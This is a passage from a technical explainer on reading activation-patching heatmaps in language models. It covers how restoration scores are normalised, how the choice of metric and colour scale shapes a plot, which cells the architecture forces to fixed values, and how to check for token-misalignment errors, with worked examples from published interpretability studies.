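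If three patches in a column each restore the whole answer, dividing the column by its total would give each one a third of the credit, even though it worked without the other two. A tall bright column also isn't evidence that many layers contributed, because it would look the same if one early layer wrote a signal and no later layer changed it. Some cells must equal 1 because of how the model's parts connect. The effects of components that work in parallel may not add up to 1, because one component's effect can depend on another's state.

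Some other methods do split an effect into parts that add up. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, score the connections between components by their conductance. They move the input from its corrupted to its clean value in small steps. At each step, they multiply the change in a connection's activation by the slope of the output with respect to that activation, and then they add up the products:

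conductance = Σ (slope at step k) × (change in activation at step k)

Conductance scores sum to the total change in the output between the two inputs, across any set of connections that is necessary and sufficient to produce the output. Restoration scores don't have this property. Even for conductance, the sum holds for only one such set at a time, so adding the scores of two successive sets counts the total effect twice.

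### Small gaps and two kinds of average

Averaging over prompts can make a few small gaps dominate the plot. Consider one cell and two pairs of prompts.

| | Gap | Effect of the patch | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pair | 10 | 5 | 0.5 |
| Second pair | 0.5 | 1 | 2.0 |
| Average of the two scores | | | 1.25 |
| Average effect divided by average gap | 5.25 | 3 | 0.57 |

The average of the scores makes the patch look as if it typically overshoots, although it restored only half the gap for the pair that the model distinguishes well. The average is also very sensitive to small gaps. If the second gap were 0.1 instead of 0.5, the average score would rise to 5.25, while the ratio of the averages would barely change, rising to 0.59. Dividing the averages weights each pair in proportion to its gap, so the first pair supplies about 95% of the weight here. This weighting is also a choice, and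 it can hide what happens on prompts where the model is unsure.

Researchers use both methods. *The Validation Gap* (2025) tests whether a circuit reproduces a model's behaviour by calculating a ratio for each pair and averaging the ratios. It searches for a circuit that scores between 99% and 101%, a range so narrow that one pair with a tiny gap could determine whether a circuit passes. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) divides one average by another and reports that the denominator stayed positive in every bootstrap resample (a random redraw of the set of prompts).

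*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* uses a third kind of average, which weights each score by its own absolute size so that near-zero values don't dilute strong ones. If nine scores are 0 and one is 0.9, the ordinary average is 0.09, but the weighted average is 0.9. The colour reflects the largest effects and may be a poor guide to a typical one.

Wu and colleagues documented how extreme the scores of individual prompts can become. They tested how well selected circuits in GPT-2 Small reproduced the model's choice between singular and plural verbs, and divided the error by the full model's gap. For one sentence, the normalised error was 0.267 with 31 connections in the circuit but reached about 80 as the circuit grew. Across sentences, the largest normalised errors occurred where the gap was near zero. Before normalisation, errors tended to be larger where the gap was larger. The enormous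 values therefore came mostly from dividing by a small gap, not from circuits that behaved very differently from the model.

One remedy is to leave out the unstable cells. In *Encoded Early, Used Late*, Okamoto and Sarti (2026) studied how Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct represents its conversation partner's expertise. They patched between dialogues that differed in one participant's expertise, and measured the confidence of a classifier that reads the partner's level from the last layer they sampled. Where the unpatched confidences differed by less than 0.05, the classifier could not tell the two dialogues apart, so they masked the cell. They masked 20.1% of the cells and give this figure in the heatmap's caption. Masked cells need their own colour, because readers would otherwise assume that patching had no effect there, when the effect could not be measured.

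Okamoto and Sarti also checked their calibration. When they patched the same layer that the classifier reads, the score should have been close to 1, and it averaged 1.01. For pairs with the same expertise level, the copied difference and the effect were both zero. These checks can catch mistakes in the code or the formula, but they don't show what an intermediate score means. A third check, which bears more directly on the result, compared the patches with random vectors of the same size. The score rose from 0.01 when they patched at layer 8 to 0.86 at layer 36, and the random vectors produced no comparable rise, so the rise is unlikely to be a general effect of disturbing later layers.

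*Inside VLM Chart Reading* (2026), a study of how models read values from bar charts, reports that no sample had a gap below 0.000001. That cut-off rules out division by zero, but it is too low to exclude a gap of 0.01, which could still turn a tiny change into a huge score.

Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, divide by the gap's absolute value, or by 1 if the gap is exactly zero. They take the absolute value because the model sometimes gets the clean prompt wrong, and maximising the usual score would then reward an even more wrong answer. As a result, when the clean run has a lower logit difference than the corrupted run, a patch that fully reproduces the clean run scores −1 instead of 1.

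### How the metric shapes the picture

The same patched runs can produce different heatmaps depending on how the researcher turns the output into a number. Another reason Heimersheim and Nanda prefer the logit difference is that the residual stream is additive, so each component's output adds a roughly fixed amount to the logit difference. The same addition can change the probability a lot or hardly at all, depending on the starting probability. The table shows what happens when a component adds 2 to the correct answer's logit and leaves the other logits unchanged.

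| Starting probability | New probability | Change in probability | Change in log probability | Change in logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.7% | 0.6 points | 1.99 | 2 |
| 27% | 73% | 46 points | 1.00 | 2 |
| 99% | 99.9% | 0.9 points | 0.01 | 2 |

A probability heatmap would show the middle case as a bright cell and the other two as almost blank. A log probability heatmap would show the first case clearly but the third only faintly, because log probability saturates when the answer is already nearly certain.

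Heimersheim and Nanda show this in GPT-2 Medium with the prompt "The Eiffel tower is located in the city of". When they patched successive layers, the logit difference rose only modestly around layer 17, but the probability of the answer jumped. The log probability levelled off after layer 17, and the probability after layer 18. A measure based on the answer's rank among all tokens jumped earlier, around layer 15, when the answer reached the top places, and hardly changed at other layers. Someone who saw only the probability curve might conclude that the model retrieves the answer at layer 17. From the rank curve they might conclude layer 15 instead, and from the logit difference they would have little reason to single out either layer.

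Rank and accuracy share this weakness because they change only when the answer crosses a threshold. If ten components each raise the logit by the same amount, only the one that happens to push the answer into first place gets credit. Accuracy is more useful for confirming a finished hypothesis, when it may be enough to know whether the model still answers correctly.

The choice of metric also changes which tokens seem important. Zhang and Nanda patched MLP outputs in GPT-2 XL across all layers and positions, five adjacent layers at a time. They divided the summed effects at the subject's last token by the summed effects at its middle tokens.

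| Corruption | Ratio with probability | Ratio with logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing the subject | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Adding noise to the subject | 1.74 | 0.77 |

With noise, the choice of metric changes which tokens have the larger total. The last token does when the researchers measure probability, and the middle tokens do when they measure the logit difference. The windows overlap, so these totals count most layers several times and aren't shares of the model's work either. The overlap is the same for both metrics, so it can't explain why they disagree.

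Probability also has a floor of zero. Zhang and Nanda looked for two heads in GPT-2 Small, 10.7 and 11.10, that lower the correct name's logit in the indirect-object task. When they replaced the repeated name with the other name, the probability of the original answer fell to 0.03 in the corrupted run, so no patch could reduce it by more than 0.03. Their detection threshold was a reduction of 0.027, which would take the probability almost to zero. Head 11.10 reduced it by only 0.022, so they detected it with logit difference but not with probability. When they replaced all the names with unrelated ones, the starting probability was only 0.0005, and they could detect neither head with probability. A probability heatmap without negative cells is therefore weak evidence that nothing in the model suppresses the answer.

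### When damage looks like recovery

The logit difference can also give false positives, because it rises when "Rome" becomes more likely or when "Paris" becomes less likely. In the corrupted run, the model usually gives "Paris" a high probability, so a patch that simply disrupts the model can lower that probability a lot and raise the logit difference.

Suppose the corrupted run gives "Paris" a probability of 90% and "Rome" 1.6%, a logit difference of about −4. A patch then disrupts the later layers, and both probabilities fall to 1%. The logit difference is now 0 and the restoration score is 0.5, even though "Rome" is less likely than before and the model has recovered no information about the Colosseum.

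Damage that makes the two answers equally likely produces exactly the tipping-point score, which is 0.5 for this pair but would be 0.75 if the clean and corrupted values were +2 and −6. A higher score means the clean answer is more likely than the other, which is harder to explain by indiscriminate damage. Below the tipping point, the score alone can't distinguish partial recovery from disruption. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend checking the logits or log probabilities of the two answers individually. They also recommend computing several metrics, which takes little extra compute once the model has run, and treat agreement between them as stronger evidence than any single metric.

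### Colour limits and clipping

Plotting software often gives each panel its own colour limits, which can cause the misreading described earlier for the three GPT-2 Small heatmaps. *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* avoids this by using a shared colour scale across the panels of its layer-by-token heatmaps.

Clipping the colour scale makes weak effects easier to see but hides differences among strong ones. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso drew the same map of connections inside Mamba's layers with the full range of values, then with values capped at 0.1, and then at 0.05. With the 0.05 cap, effects of 0.06 and 0.6 would have the same colour. Readers can still recover the difference because the captions give the caps and the uncapped map is there for comparison.

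Clipping the scores before averaging does more harm because it changes the result, not just its colour. If a cell scores 0.6 for one pair and −0.6 for another, the average is 0. Setting negative scores to 0 first raises the average to 0.3, so the cell appears to have a consistent benefit when it doesn't. *Inside VLM Chart Reading* states that it doesn't clip its scores.

A diverging scale uses one hue for positive values, another for negative values and a pale colour between them. For denoising, the pale colour should be at 0, where the patch has no effect. If the software centres the scale on the middle of the data, a plot that runs from −0.2 to 1.0 will be palest at 0.4, and a patch that scores 0.3 will look harmful. For noising scored with the same formula, the neutral value is 1. Some researchers plot 1 minus the score to move the neutral value back to 0. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso do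 this in several heatmaps, where 0 means that the model behaves as in the clean run and 1 means that it behaves as in the corrupted run.

### Why researchers normalise anyway

Raw effects are hard to compare across prompts and models. An effect of 2 logits nearly reverses a weak preference but hardly changes a strong one, and an average of raw effects gives most weight to the prompts where the model is most confident. Different models also produce logits on different scales. Dividing by a gap gives the effects a common reference, so a researcher can compare a head with a residual-stream state, or one position with another, across a set of prompts.

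The reference can be something other than the clean run. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* compares models by dividing each effect by the average gain from a strong patch. This patch replaces the final token's state after every remaining layer with its value from the correct prompt. A value of 1 means that an intervention changed the answers as much as the strong patch did on average. The score compares effects on behaviour and does not measure whether two interventions produce similar internal states.

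Scores that share a common reference can still hide large differences in the raw effect of patching. Kulumba, Vimont and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Authorship Signal Emerge in Encoder-Based Language Models?*, patched models that judge whether two passages have the same author. Because small gaps made their percentage scores unstable, they based most of their main figures on how often the patched model ranked the right passage first. A model that averages its token vectors before comparing passages reached nearly perfect recovery on this measure by layer 13. Yet patching one of its layers changed the raw similarity score about ten times less than in a model that compares tokens directly. The ranking measure was also too coarse to show gradual changes early in training, so they used percentages for that plot and warned that the extremes on its axis reflected the instability.

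Normalised scores are therefore most useful with the raw numbers beside them. For a single pair, the clean and corrupted values of the metric are enough for a reader to convert every colour back into logits and find the tipping point. For an averaged heatmap, the reader needs the typical and smallest gaps, the cut-off for small gaps, and the number of pairs or cells removed by that cut-off. The caption should also state whether the researcher averaged the scores or divided the averages, and whether any values lie beyond the colour limits. For the brightest cells, the separate changes in the log probabilities of "Rome" and "Paris" would show whether the patch restored the clean answer or only suppressed the corrupted one.

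## What the layer and position axes can tell in residual-stream plots

In a residual-stream plot, the transformer architecture fixes the scores of some cells regardless of what the model has learned, so a reader can fill them in before anyone runs the model. A bright cell among these can't show when or where the model did its computation, though it is natural to read the layer axis as time and the position axis as location.

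### Scores known in advance

In this example, denoising uses the Colosseum and Louvre prompts, which differ only in the second token. The plot has one row for the embeddings, before the first layer, and one for the residual stream after each layer.

- In the embedding row, the score at "Colosseum" is exactly 1. The patch swaps the embedding of "Louvre" for that of "Colosseum", so the model simply processes the clean prompt.
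- Elsewhere in the embedding row, the score is 0, because both prompts have the same token there.
- At the first "The", the score is 0 in every row, because this position comes before the first difference.
- After the last layer, the score is exactly 1 at "of" and 0 at every other position, because the model predicts the next token from the final position alone.

For GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, such a plot has 49 × 7 = 343 cells, and these rules fix the values of 61 of them. A reader can learn about the model only from the other 282, which lie between the two outer rows at the positions from "Colosseum" onwards.

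Most plots include only one of the two outer rows. Patching at the start of each layer covers the embeddings but not the state after the last layer, while patching at the end of each layer covers that final state but not the embeddings. Either way, one edge of the plot contains a full score that the setup guarantees, so it isn't a finding. Under noising, if the scoring formula stays the same, the forced zeros become ones and the forced ones become zeros.

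A cell that should score exactly 0 may not, because the runs may use different arithmetic. In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, Rana (2026) processed the same prompts in different batches at reduced numerical precision. The next-token probabilities differed by a median of 0.003, and by as much as 0.18 for one of 250 prompts. A score of 0.01 in such a cell is therefore no cause for concern.

### Complete and partial cuts

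The forced scores of 1 follow from a general result. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) defines a cut as a set of internal states that determines the output, given only what both runs share, such as the weights and position indices. It calls a cut complete if it consists of all positions of one layer, or of the last layer's output at the final position. Copying a complete cut from the clean run changes the output exactly as much as replacing the whole prompt would, so the restoration score is 1.

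Everything after the cut depends only on the states at the cut and on what both runs share. Once those states match the clean run, the remaining computation and the output match it too. This requires prompts of equal length, with aligned positions and the same padding, but it holds for any task and regardless of what the model has learned.

This also explains why patching the embedding of "Colosseum" must give a score of 1. The embeddings in the two runs differ only at that position, so patching it has the same effect as copying the whole embedding row from the clean run. If the subject has three tokens and all three differ, only patching all three embeddings together is guaranteed to give 1.

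From the first layer on, attention can carry information about the landmark to later positions, and a single position then no longer determines the output. Tanyel and Ayvaz use "partial cut" for a set of positions that does not determine the output by itself, and note that most published maps patch one. Their example uses movie reviews in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model. The two versions of a review differ in an adjective and a verb, and the measure is how strongly the model favours "terrible" over "great" as the next word. At layer 2, patching only the adjective or only the verb has about half the effect of patching every position. Each word holds about half of the information, as it did from the start, but someone who saw only the adjective's cell might conclude that half had already moved to another position by layer 2.

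A partial cut can also restore more than the full effect. In Pythia-410m, another small model, Tanyel and Ayvaz patched the adjective and verb positions together and restored 120.3% of the full effect at layer 14 and 121.7% at layer 15. The mixture of clean and corrupted states moved the output further than the clean prompt did. This happened in only one of the seven models they compared, but it means that a score above 1 in the middle of a plot isn't necessarily an error, though a score clearly above 1 in a forced cell always is.

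### A small grid

Suppose a model with six layers handles the landmark prompts as follows. Layer 2 carries a quarter of the effect from "Colosseum" to "city". Layer 3 carries another quarter from "Colosseum" straight to "of", and layer 4 carries the remaining half the same way. Layer 5 then takes the quarter waiting at "city" to "of". If these contributions simply add up, denoising gives this grid:

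| State patched | The | Colosseum | is, in, the | city | of |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After layer 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After layer 2 | 0 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| After layer 3 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| After layer 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| After layer 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| After layer 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The top row, the bottom row and the column for "The" would be the same for any model. Everything specific to this model is in the remaining cells. From layer 3 to layer 4, the score at "Colosseum" falls from 0.5 to 0 while the score at "of" rises from 0.25 to 0.75. Researchers often describe this pattern as information moving from one position to another, which is correct here. Some information also passes through "city", which is easier to miss because the cells there are faint.

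Each row sums to 1 only because the contributions in this example are additive. In real models they interact, so the sum can be higher or lower, but patching a whole row at once must still restore exactly 1. So even if every cell in a row is dark, the model still has the information at that depth, though readers commonly assume it has been lost. The information may be spread over several positions, none of which is enough by itself. Patching those positions together would test this.

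### What a step from one row to the next measures

The steps between layers in the two outer columns have a precise meaning. All positions before "Colosseum" are the same in both runs, so once a patch makes the vector at "Colosseum" clean, it stays clean through all later layers. When we patch after layer 3, layer 4's attention at the later positions can read a Colosseum vector, but when we patch after layer 4, it can only read a Louvre vector. This is the only difference between the two patched runs, so the drop from 0.5 to 0 measures the effect of what layer 4 moves from the changed word to later positions.

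The same comparison works at "of", because no other position can attend to the last one. If the patch comes after layer 3, layer 4 combines a clean vector at "of" with Louvre vectors elsewhere. If it comes after layer 4, the patch replaces that layer's output at "of" with the clean output. The rise from 0.25 to 0.75 therefore measures what layer 4 moves to the final position from other positions.

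Neither step reflects work the model does within a single position. Suppose an MLP at "Colosseum" retrieves the fact that the building is in Rome. The vector there is clean both before and after that MLP, so the retrieval causes no step in the column. The same is true of an MLP at "of" that turns "the city of this landmark" into a prediction of "Rome". The boundaries of the bright regions show where information leaves one position and where it arrives at another, but they can't show whether a bright region early in the network marks stored facts.

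Positions in the middle, such as "city", both receive information and pass it on, so their steps reflect both. The argument also assumes that only one token differs. If several differ, a state patched to its clean value at one of them can pick up corrupted information from another in the next layer.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *From Reasoning to Answer*, found this kind of hand-over in models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They studied three smaller models distilled from DeepSeek R1, using questions such as "Considering sides of pentagon, which is correct: 5 or 6?" The corrupted version asked about a hexagon. The models generated reasoning and an answer for each version. The researchers then patched the residual stream at the token in the reasoning that names the result, and at the tokens just before the final answer.

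In the main example, patching the reasoning token restored up to about half of the logit difference. This effect faded in the later layers, at around the same depth where patching the tokens before the answer began to have an effect. Plots that combine many questions show the same transition for two different phrasings of the reasoning. It isn't surprising that patching a single token didn't restore the other half, since most of the reasoning differed between the two versions and the patch replaced only part of it.

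Zhang and colleagues suggest that attention heads in the transitional layers carry the result from the reasoning to the answer. The matching depths fit that account, but they would also fit a model that moves the result to some third position and then from there to the answer, as the toy model does with "city". Blocking attention between the reasoning and the answer would help distinguish these accounts.

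### Why the brightest layer is not where the work happened

At the final position the two prompts have the same token, so the embeddings there cancel. The difference that a patch after layer l copies is then the sum of everything written since:

d(of, l) = Σ [Δa(of, k) + Δm(of, k)], for k = 1 to l

Here Δa(of, k) is the clean attention output of layer k at this position minus the corrupted one, and Δm(of, k) is the same difference for the MLP. A patch after layer 40 copies the results of all forty layers. The final position's column usually gets brighter with depth and must end at 1, so a researcher who picks its brightest layer will tend to pick a late one in any model, for any task.

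In the small grid, the score at "of" is highest after layers 5 and 6, but layer 4 contributed the most and layer 6 contributed nothing. The change in score from one layer to the next is a better guide to a layer's contribution than the score itself, although it reflects only information that arrived from other positions.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Calling Is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, ran into this problem when they studied how a model chooses between tools such as a weather service and a translator. They swapped hidden states between requests that need different tools. When they replaced the whole state one layer at a time, the results pointed to the later layers. They classed this result as correlational and went on to patch individual components. Their caution about location is justified, although "correlational" is an odd word for an intervention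 that changes the output.

By contrast, the two attention heads with the largest individual effects in Gemma 3 4B were in the middle of the network. Replacing only a middle layer's attention output at the last prompt token restored about 0.4 of the gap between the two tools' scores in both Gemma 3 4B and Qwen 3 4B. A late whole-state patch can restore more because it includes what those middle layers wrote.

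In the same study, replacing the attention or MLP output at every token of the request in the first layer of Qwen 3 4B restored 0.99 of the gap. Wu and colleagues point out that this patch nearly replaces the whole request with the other one, and so it "cannot locate the choice". Any model would score near 1 under such a nearly complete cut, so the result is not evidence that Qwen picks its tool in the first layer.

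### When later layers read the corrupted prompt again

In the small grid, a patch at "of" after layer 3 makes the vector there entirely clean but restores only a quarter of the effect, because layers 4 and 5 then read from "Louvre" and "city" and add corrupted information to the clean vector. This re-reading can hide a signal completely. Suppose a model copies the landmark to "of" in layer 2 and again in layer 5, and only the later copy affects the answer. A patch after layer 2 would then score 0 even though the patched state identifies the Colosseum, so a dark cell near the top of the final column doesn't show that the information is absent.

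Rana's experiment on negative instructions is an example. The baseline prompt asks for a one-word answer to something like "The capital of France is", and the other prompt adds an instruction not to use the word "Paris". Rana ran Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the prompt with the instruction, replaced the residual stream with its baseline value at the position where the answer begins, and measured the change in the probability of the forbidden word. The model has 28 layers, numbered from 0 to 27.

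Patching after any of layers 0 to 17 changed the probability by less than 0.01. Rana attributes this to the patch covering only one position, so that later layers can still read the instruction from the others. This is a better explanation than that the instruction plays no part until layer 18.

The later rows support this more strongly than the early ones. The table shows the average change for prompts on which the model obeyed the instruction.

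| State patched | Change in the forbidden word's probability |
|---|---|
| After layers 0 to 17 | Less than 0.01 in either direction |
| After layers 24 and 25 | +0.02 to +0.07 |
| After layer 26 | +0.24 |
| After layer 27 | +0.38 |

The last figure, 0.38, is a forced cell. Layer 27 is the final layer, so patching after it reproduces the baseline output, and the figure is just the average difference between the two prompts for this group. The layer 25 result is more interesting. After that patch, nothing at the answer position depends on the instruction, but the model still suppresses most of the forbidden word's probability. Only attention in layers 26 and 27 could have brought the instruction's influence back.

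When Rana patched the attention output of one layer at a time, the probability changed by at most 0.10. This is consistent with several layers contributing to the effect, and it means the sharp rise at the end can't be credited to any one of them. On prompts where the model disobeyed, the baseline state lowered the forbidden word's probability, by up to 0.15 after layer 24. Averaging over obedient and disobedient prompts would have partly cancelled the two effects.

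Re-reading a plot can also make it more informative. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) patched whole residual-stream states in Llama-3.1-8B between 4,096 pairs of questions such as "What day is two days after Monday?" (Wednesday) and "What day is five days after Thursday?" (Tuesday). When the last position at layer 15 was patched from the first question into the second, the model added the first question's offset to the second question's starting point in 81% of cases. In this example, the answer would be "Saturday", two days after Thursday.

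The patched state therefore supplied the number two but not the weekday, which the model took afterwards from the receiving question. The result also shows that later layers mostly didn't retrieve the number again. If they had, the answer would have stayed at Tuesday.

Patching the weekday's position stopped having an effect by about layer 17. Patching the last position made the model give the other question's answer, Wednesday, from about layer 18 onward. Feucht and colleagues infer that the number reaches the last position first, around layer 15, and that an attention head in layer 18 then brings the weekday there.

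After layer 17, the cells at the weekday position are dark because later layers don't depend on that position for the weekday, so changing it there no longer affects the answer. These cells are easy to misread as a loss of information, but the weekday is still represented there. The researchers trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the vectors at that position, and the probes recovered the circular arrangement of the weekdays across the layers.

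The bright region at the last position doesn't show whether the model adds the two numbers there or works out the answer somewhere else and copies it over. Feucht and colleagues favour addition at the last position, since they could change the number there without changing the weekday. Even so, the plot can't show which later step adds them. Once the last position has both the number and the weekday, copying its state will give the other question's answer, whether or not the model has added anything yet.

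To find the step, they used distributed alignment search to look for small subspaces that each hold one item. Just before the MLP in layer 18, replacing only the weekday succeeded 98.7% of the time, and replacing only the number succeeded 98.5% of the time. In the version of the task with months, success for the starting month fell by about 80 percentage points just after that MLP. These results place much of the addition inside a single MLP, which a plot of whole residual-stream states could not have done.

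### Patching several layers at once

Some researchers patch a window of neighbouring layers in each cell to get a stronger effect. In the residual stream, this mostly moves the boundaries in the plot. At the final position, each patch overwrites the result of the earlier patches, and no other position reads from the final one, so patching the window has the same effect as patching its last layer alone. At a single changed word, the first patch makes the vector clean at every later layer, so patching the window has the same effect as patching its first layer alone.

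If the plot labels each five-layer window by its middle layer, the changed word appears to fade two layers too late and the final position appears to brighten two layers too early. The two bright regions then overlap too much, so a quick shift from one position to the other can look as if both positions matter for many layers.

Windows of MLP outputs behave differently, because each MLP adds its own vector and a window can restore every vector within it. The main problem here is that the window blurs an effect across layers. With Meng and colleagues' ten-layer windows, a single MLP that had all the influence would produce ten bright cells in a row.

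A smaller version of this blur may explain why Zhang and Nanda's plots for GPT-2 XL, made with five-layer windows, show large effects in the first three layers. They attribute these effects to the first MLP, which strongly influences GPT-2's output on any task. Each window reaches two layers in each direction, so a window centred on any of the first three layers includes that MLP, and one component can produce large effects in three cells.

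Zhang and Nanda found that patching a window of neighbouring MLPs together gives more pronounced peaks than summing the effects of single-layer patches. The two methods would agree if the effects were additive, but they can disagree when the MLPs depend on one another. Suppose a later component responds only when two neighbouring MLPs are both clean. Patching either one alone scores 0, so the sum is also 0, but patching both might score 0.4.

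Patching a window of adjacent layers can show an effect that single-layer patches miss. But the peak reflects the whole group of layers, so it isn't evidence that the layer labelled at the centre matters more than the others. Repeating the sweep with narrower windows would show how much of the peak's location and width comes from the windowing. If the peak disappears when layers are patched one at a time, the claim should be about the group.

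### Misaligned tokens and misplaced patches

Checking the forced cells takes almost no work and can reveal mistakes that are easy to miss in an attractive heatmap. The scores below apply to denoising with prompts that differ in one token.

| Patch | Required score | What a clearly different score suggests |
|---|---|---|
| The changed word's embedding | 1 | The prompts differ elsewhere, or the patch missed the word |
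| Any position before the changed word | 0 | Shifted tokens, or a state left over from an earlier patch |
| Final position after the last layer | 1 | A saved state from the wrong layer or position |
| Other positions after the last layer | 0 | A patch that also affects the final position |
| All positions after any one layer | 1 | Prompts with different lengths or padding |

Rare names often cause misalignment between the two prompts. If the tokenizer splits "Colosseum" into three tokens but "Louvre" into two, every later word is one position off. A patch at "city" in one prompt then copies the state of a neighbouring word from the other. Some cells after the landmark in the embedding row would then be nonzero, when they should all be 0.

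Zhang and colleagues faced a harder version of the problem because their models generated reasoning of different lengths for the two questions. They padded the reasoning and the answer to equal lengths and inserted a phrase with the same format at the same positions in both. They patched only that phrase and a few tokens at the end, so their plots omit most of the reasoning, but each cell compares tokens with the same role.

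Layer indices can also be off by one. A list of saved states that starts with the embeddings has one more entry than the model has layers, so entry 10 may be the input to one layer and the output of another. Copying from the neighbouring entry by mistake often produces a plausible plot, because adjacent states are similar. Errors can also carry over from one cell to the next. In the first version of Rana's study, the code reused a saved state that earlier patches had modified. Rana later reran everything with a fresh pass for each patch and confirmed that patching nothing left the output exactly unchanged.

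The forced cells also cast doubt on a published diagnosis of an indexing error. In *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers*, Marín (2026) gave models a factual question followed by a single token, either the correct answer or a wrong one. Marín then replaced the residual stream entering each layer of the wrong-answer run with its value from the correct-answer run, and computed the restoration score for the correct token's logit.

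In StableLM-2 1.6B, the average score was about 1 or higher at every depth, and 1.38 on one category of questions. Marín excluded these results as an artefact, arguing that a valid patch could not recover the answer from the input to the first layer or score above 1. Marín attributes the scores to code that matched saved states with the wrong layers for this model, so that every patch inserted a nearly final state. The average score was close to 0 in LLaMA-2 13B and about 0.2 in the middle layers of Mistral 7B. Marín accepted these results and concluded that no single layer accounts for how these models treat right and wrong answers.

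The two runs differ only in their last token, and the model makes its prediction from that position. The states at all earlier positions are identical in both runs, so patching only those would score exactly 0. At every layer, including the input to the first, the state at the last position carries the whole difference between the runs, so a valid patch there must score exactly 1.

The accepted results fit neither possibility. In LLaMA-2 13B, the scores averaged about 0 with a standard deviation of nearly 1. Small gaps between the runs can't explain this, because a patched output identical to the clean one scores 1 however small the gap. StableLM-2 comes closest to the required average, but its scores also vary too much for a valid patch. An indexing error there is still possible, but full recovery at every layer is not evidence of one. Marín's conclusion that no single layer is responsible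 has little support until someone repeats the experiment with a patch that passes these checks.

The paper describes one-token answers, but its sample items give whole sentences, which could weaken this objection. If the models processed those sentences, the runs would differ at several positions, and patching only one position would not necessarily restore everything.

### A "top layer" for good and bad news

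*Negative Before Positive* concludes that models process negative outcomes early and positive ones later, but this conclusion depends on which positions its patches covered. The study patches from good-news and bad-news prompts into a shared neutral prompt and records a "top layer" for each. This layer typically falls 53% to 66% of the way through the network for good news and 14% to 27% for bad news.

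The heatmaps in the paper's appendix come from patching one position at a time, but the description of the main sweep omits which positions were patched. If the sweep patched all of them, each patch would replace the entire residual stream at that layer and restore the full difference between the two prompts. Any ranking of the layers would then reflect only rounding errors.

The sweep probably patched only some positions, possibly just the last one. If it had patched every position at a layer together, the largest patch effect for each prompt would equal the difference between its clean and corrupted scores, and the two would rank the prompts almost identically. The paper's reported rank correlations range from −0.68 to +0.37.

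The paper defines the patch effect as the change in the valence score and the top layer as the one with the maximum effect. A successful patch from a bad-news prompt lowers the score, so its effect is negative. Read literally, the definition makes the top layer for these patches the one where the patch lowered the score least. At the last position, this would tend to be an early layer, where the patch does almost nothing. A model that handled good and bad news in the same layers could therefore produce the reported difference.

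The paper also calls the peak value a magnitude, so the code may ignore the sign. But the heatmaps use bright colours for positive effects in the bad-news panels too. The paper's steering test, which adds a direction to the model's states to push its output one way, also fits the literal reading. A bad-news direction taken from the early top layers had the reverse of the expected effect in one model and a weak effect in the other two.

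Misaligned words add to the uncertainty. The clean prompt "I just got accepted into my dream PhD program today" is paired with the neutral prompt "I just received an email about my PhD program today". If each word is one token, they have the same length, but a patch at the fourth position replaces the activation for "an" with the one for "accepted". Where lengths differ, the study pads the shorter prompt on the left, which aligns the ends of the prompts but shifts the earlier words.

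To test the claim, the study could name the patched positions and define the peak for bad news as the most negative effect. If those peaks were still early, the difference between good and bad news would no longer depend on the sign of the effect.

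## Whether a bright cell marks where information is stored

A bright cell at the word "Colosseum" in the middle layers is not enough to show that the model stores the building's location there. The best-known heatmaps in the field come from Meng and colleagues, who argued that MLPs in the middle layers of GPT-2 XL store facts about the subject of a sentence. Their evidence was causal tracing, a variant that disables the MLPs, and edits to the model's weights. Later summaries often leave out the last two. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025), for example, credits causal tracing with pinpointing these MLPs as the primary site of factual storage and retrieval.

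### Two bright sites in GPT-2 XL

Meng and colleagues averaged their heatmaps over 1,000 facts. Noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by an average of 18.6 points, and each cell shows how much of that loss was recovered by restoring one state. The heatmaps show a bright late site at the prompt's last token, in the final layers, which was unsurprising, and a bright early site at the subject's last token, in the middle layers, which was a new discovery.

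To find which part of the network produced the early site, they also restored MLP outputs and attention outputs separately, ten layers at a time.

| State restored at the subject's last token | Peak recovery | Fraction of the 18.6-point loss |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream after one layer | 8.7 points | 47% |
| Ten MLP outputs | 6.6 points | 35% |
| Ten attention outputs | 1.6 points | 9% |

At the prompt's last token, attention mattered more than the MLPs. This suggested that MLPs recall the fact at the subject and attention later copies it to the end of the prompt. However, the early MLP peak is modest, and it is much less pronounced when the subject is replaced with another real subject instead of being corrupted with noise.

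### Disabling the MLPs

A residual-stream plot can't show whether the MLPs at the subject do anything useful, so Meng and colleagues modified the experiment.

1. In the corrupted run, they saved the output of every MLP at the subject token.
2. They ran the noisy prompt again and restored the residual stream at that token after one layer.
3. They held the later MLP outputs at that token to their saved, corrupted values, so that these MLPs couldn't respond to the restored state.

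Step 3 would make little difference if the restored state already contained everything that later layers need. It made little difference for states in the higher layers, but states in the lowest layers lost their effect. Holding the attention outputs fixed in the same way produced no such contrast between layers. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLP computation in the middle layers is essential for recalling a fact.

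This is better evidence than the heatmaps alone because it separates states that the MLPs still have to process from states they have already processed. Some of the loss could instead come from the corrupted outputs that frozen MLPs keep adding to the stream, since a patch in a low layer has more frozen MLPs after it than a patch in a high one. The attention comparison makes this unlikely to explain the whole result, since frozen attention layers add corrupted outputs too.

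The experiment still doesn't show what the MLPs do. Suppose the tokenizer splits "Colosseum" into three pieces. The MLPs might combine the pieces into a vector that identifies the building, and an attention head in a later layer might turn that vector into "Rome". Disabling the MLPs would then stop the model from answering correctly, even though the attention head's weights store the link between the building and the city.

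### From restoring an answer to storing a fact

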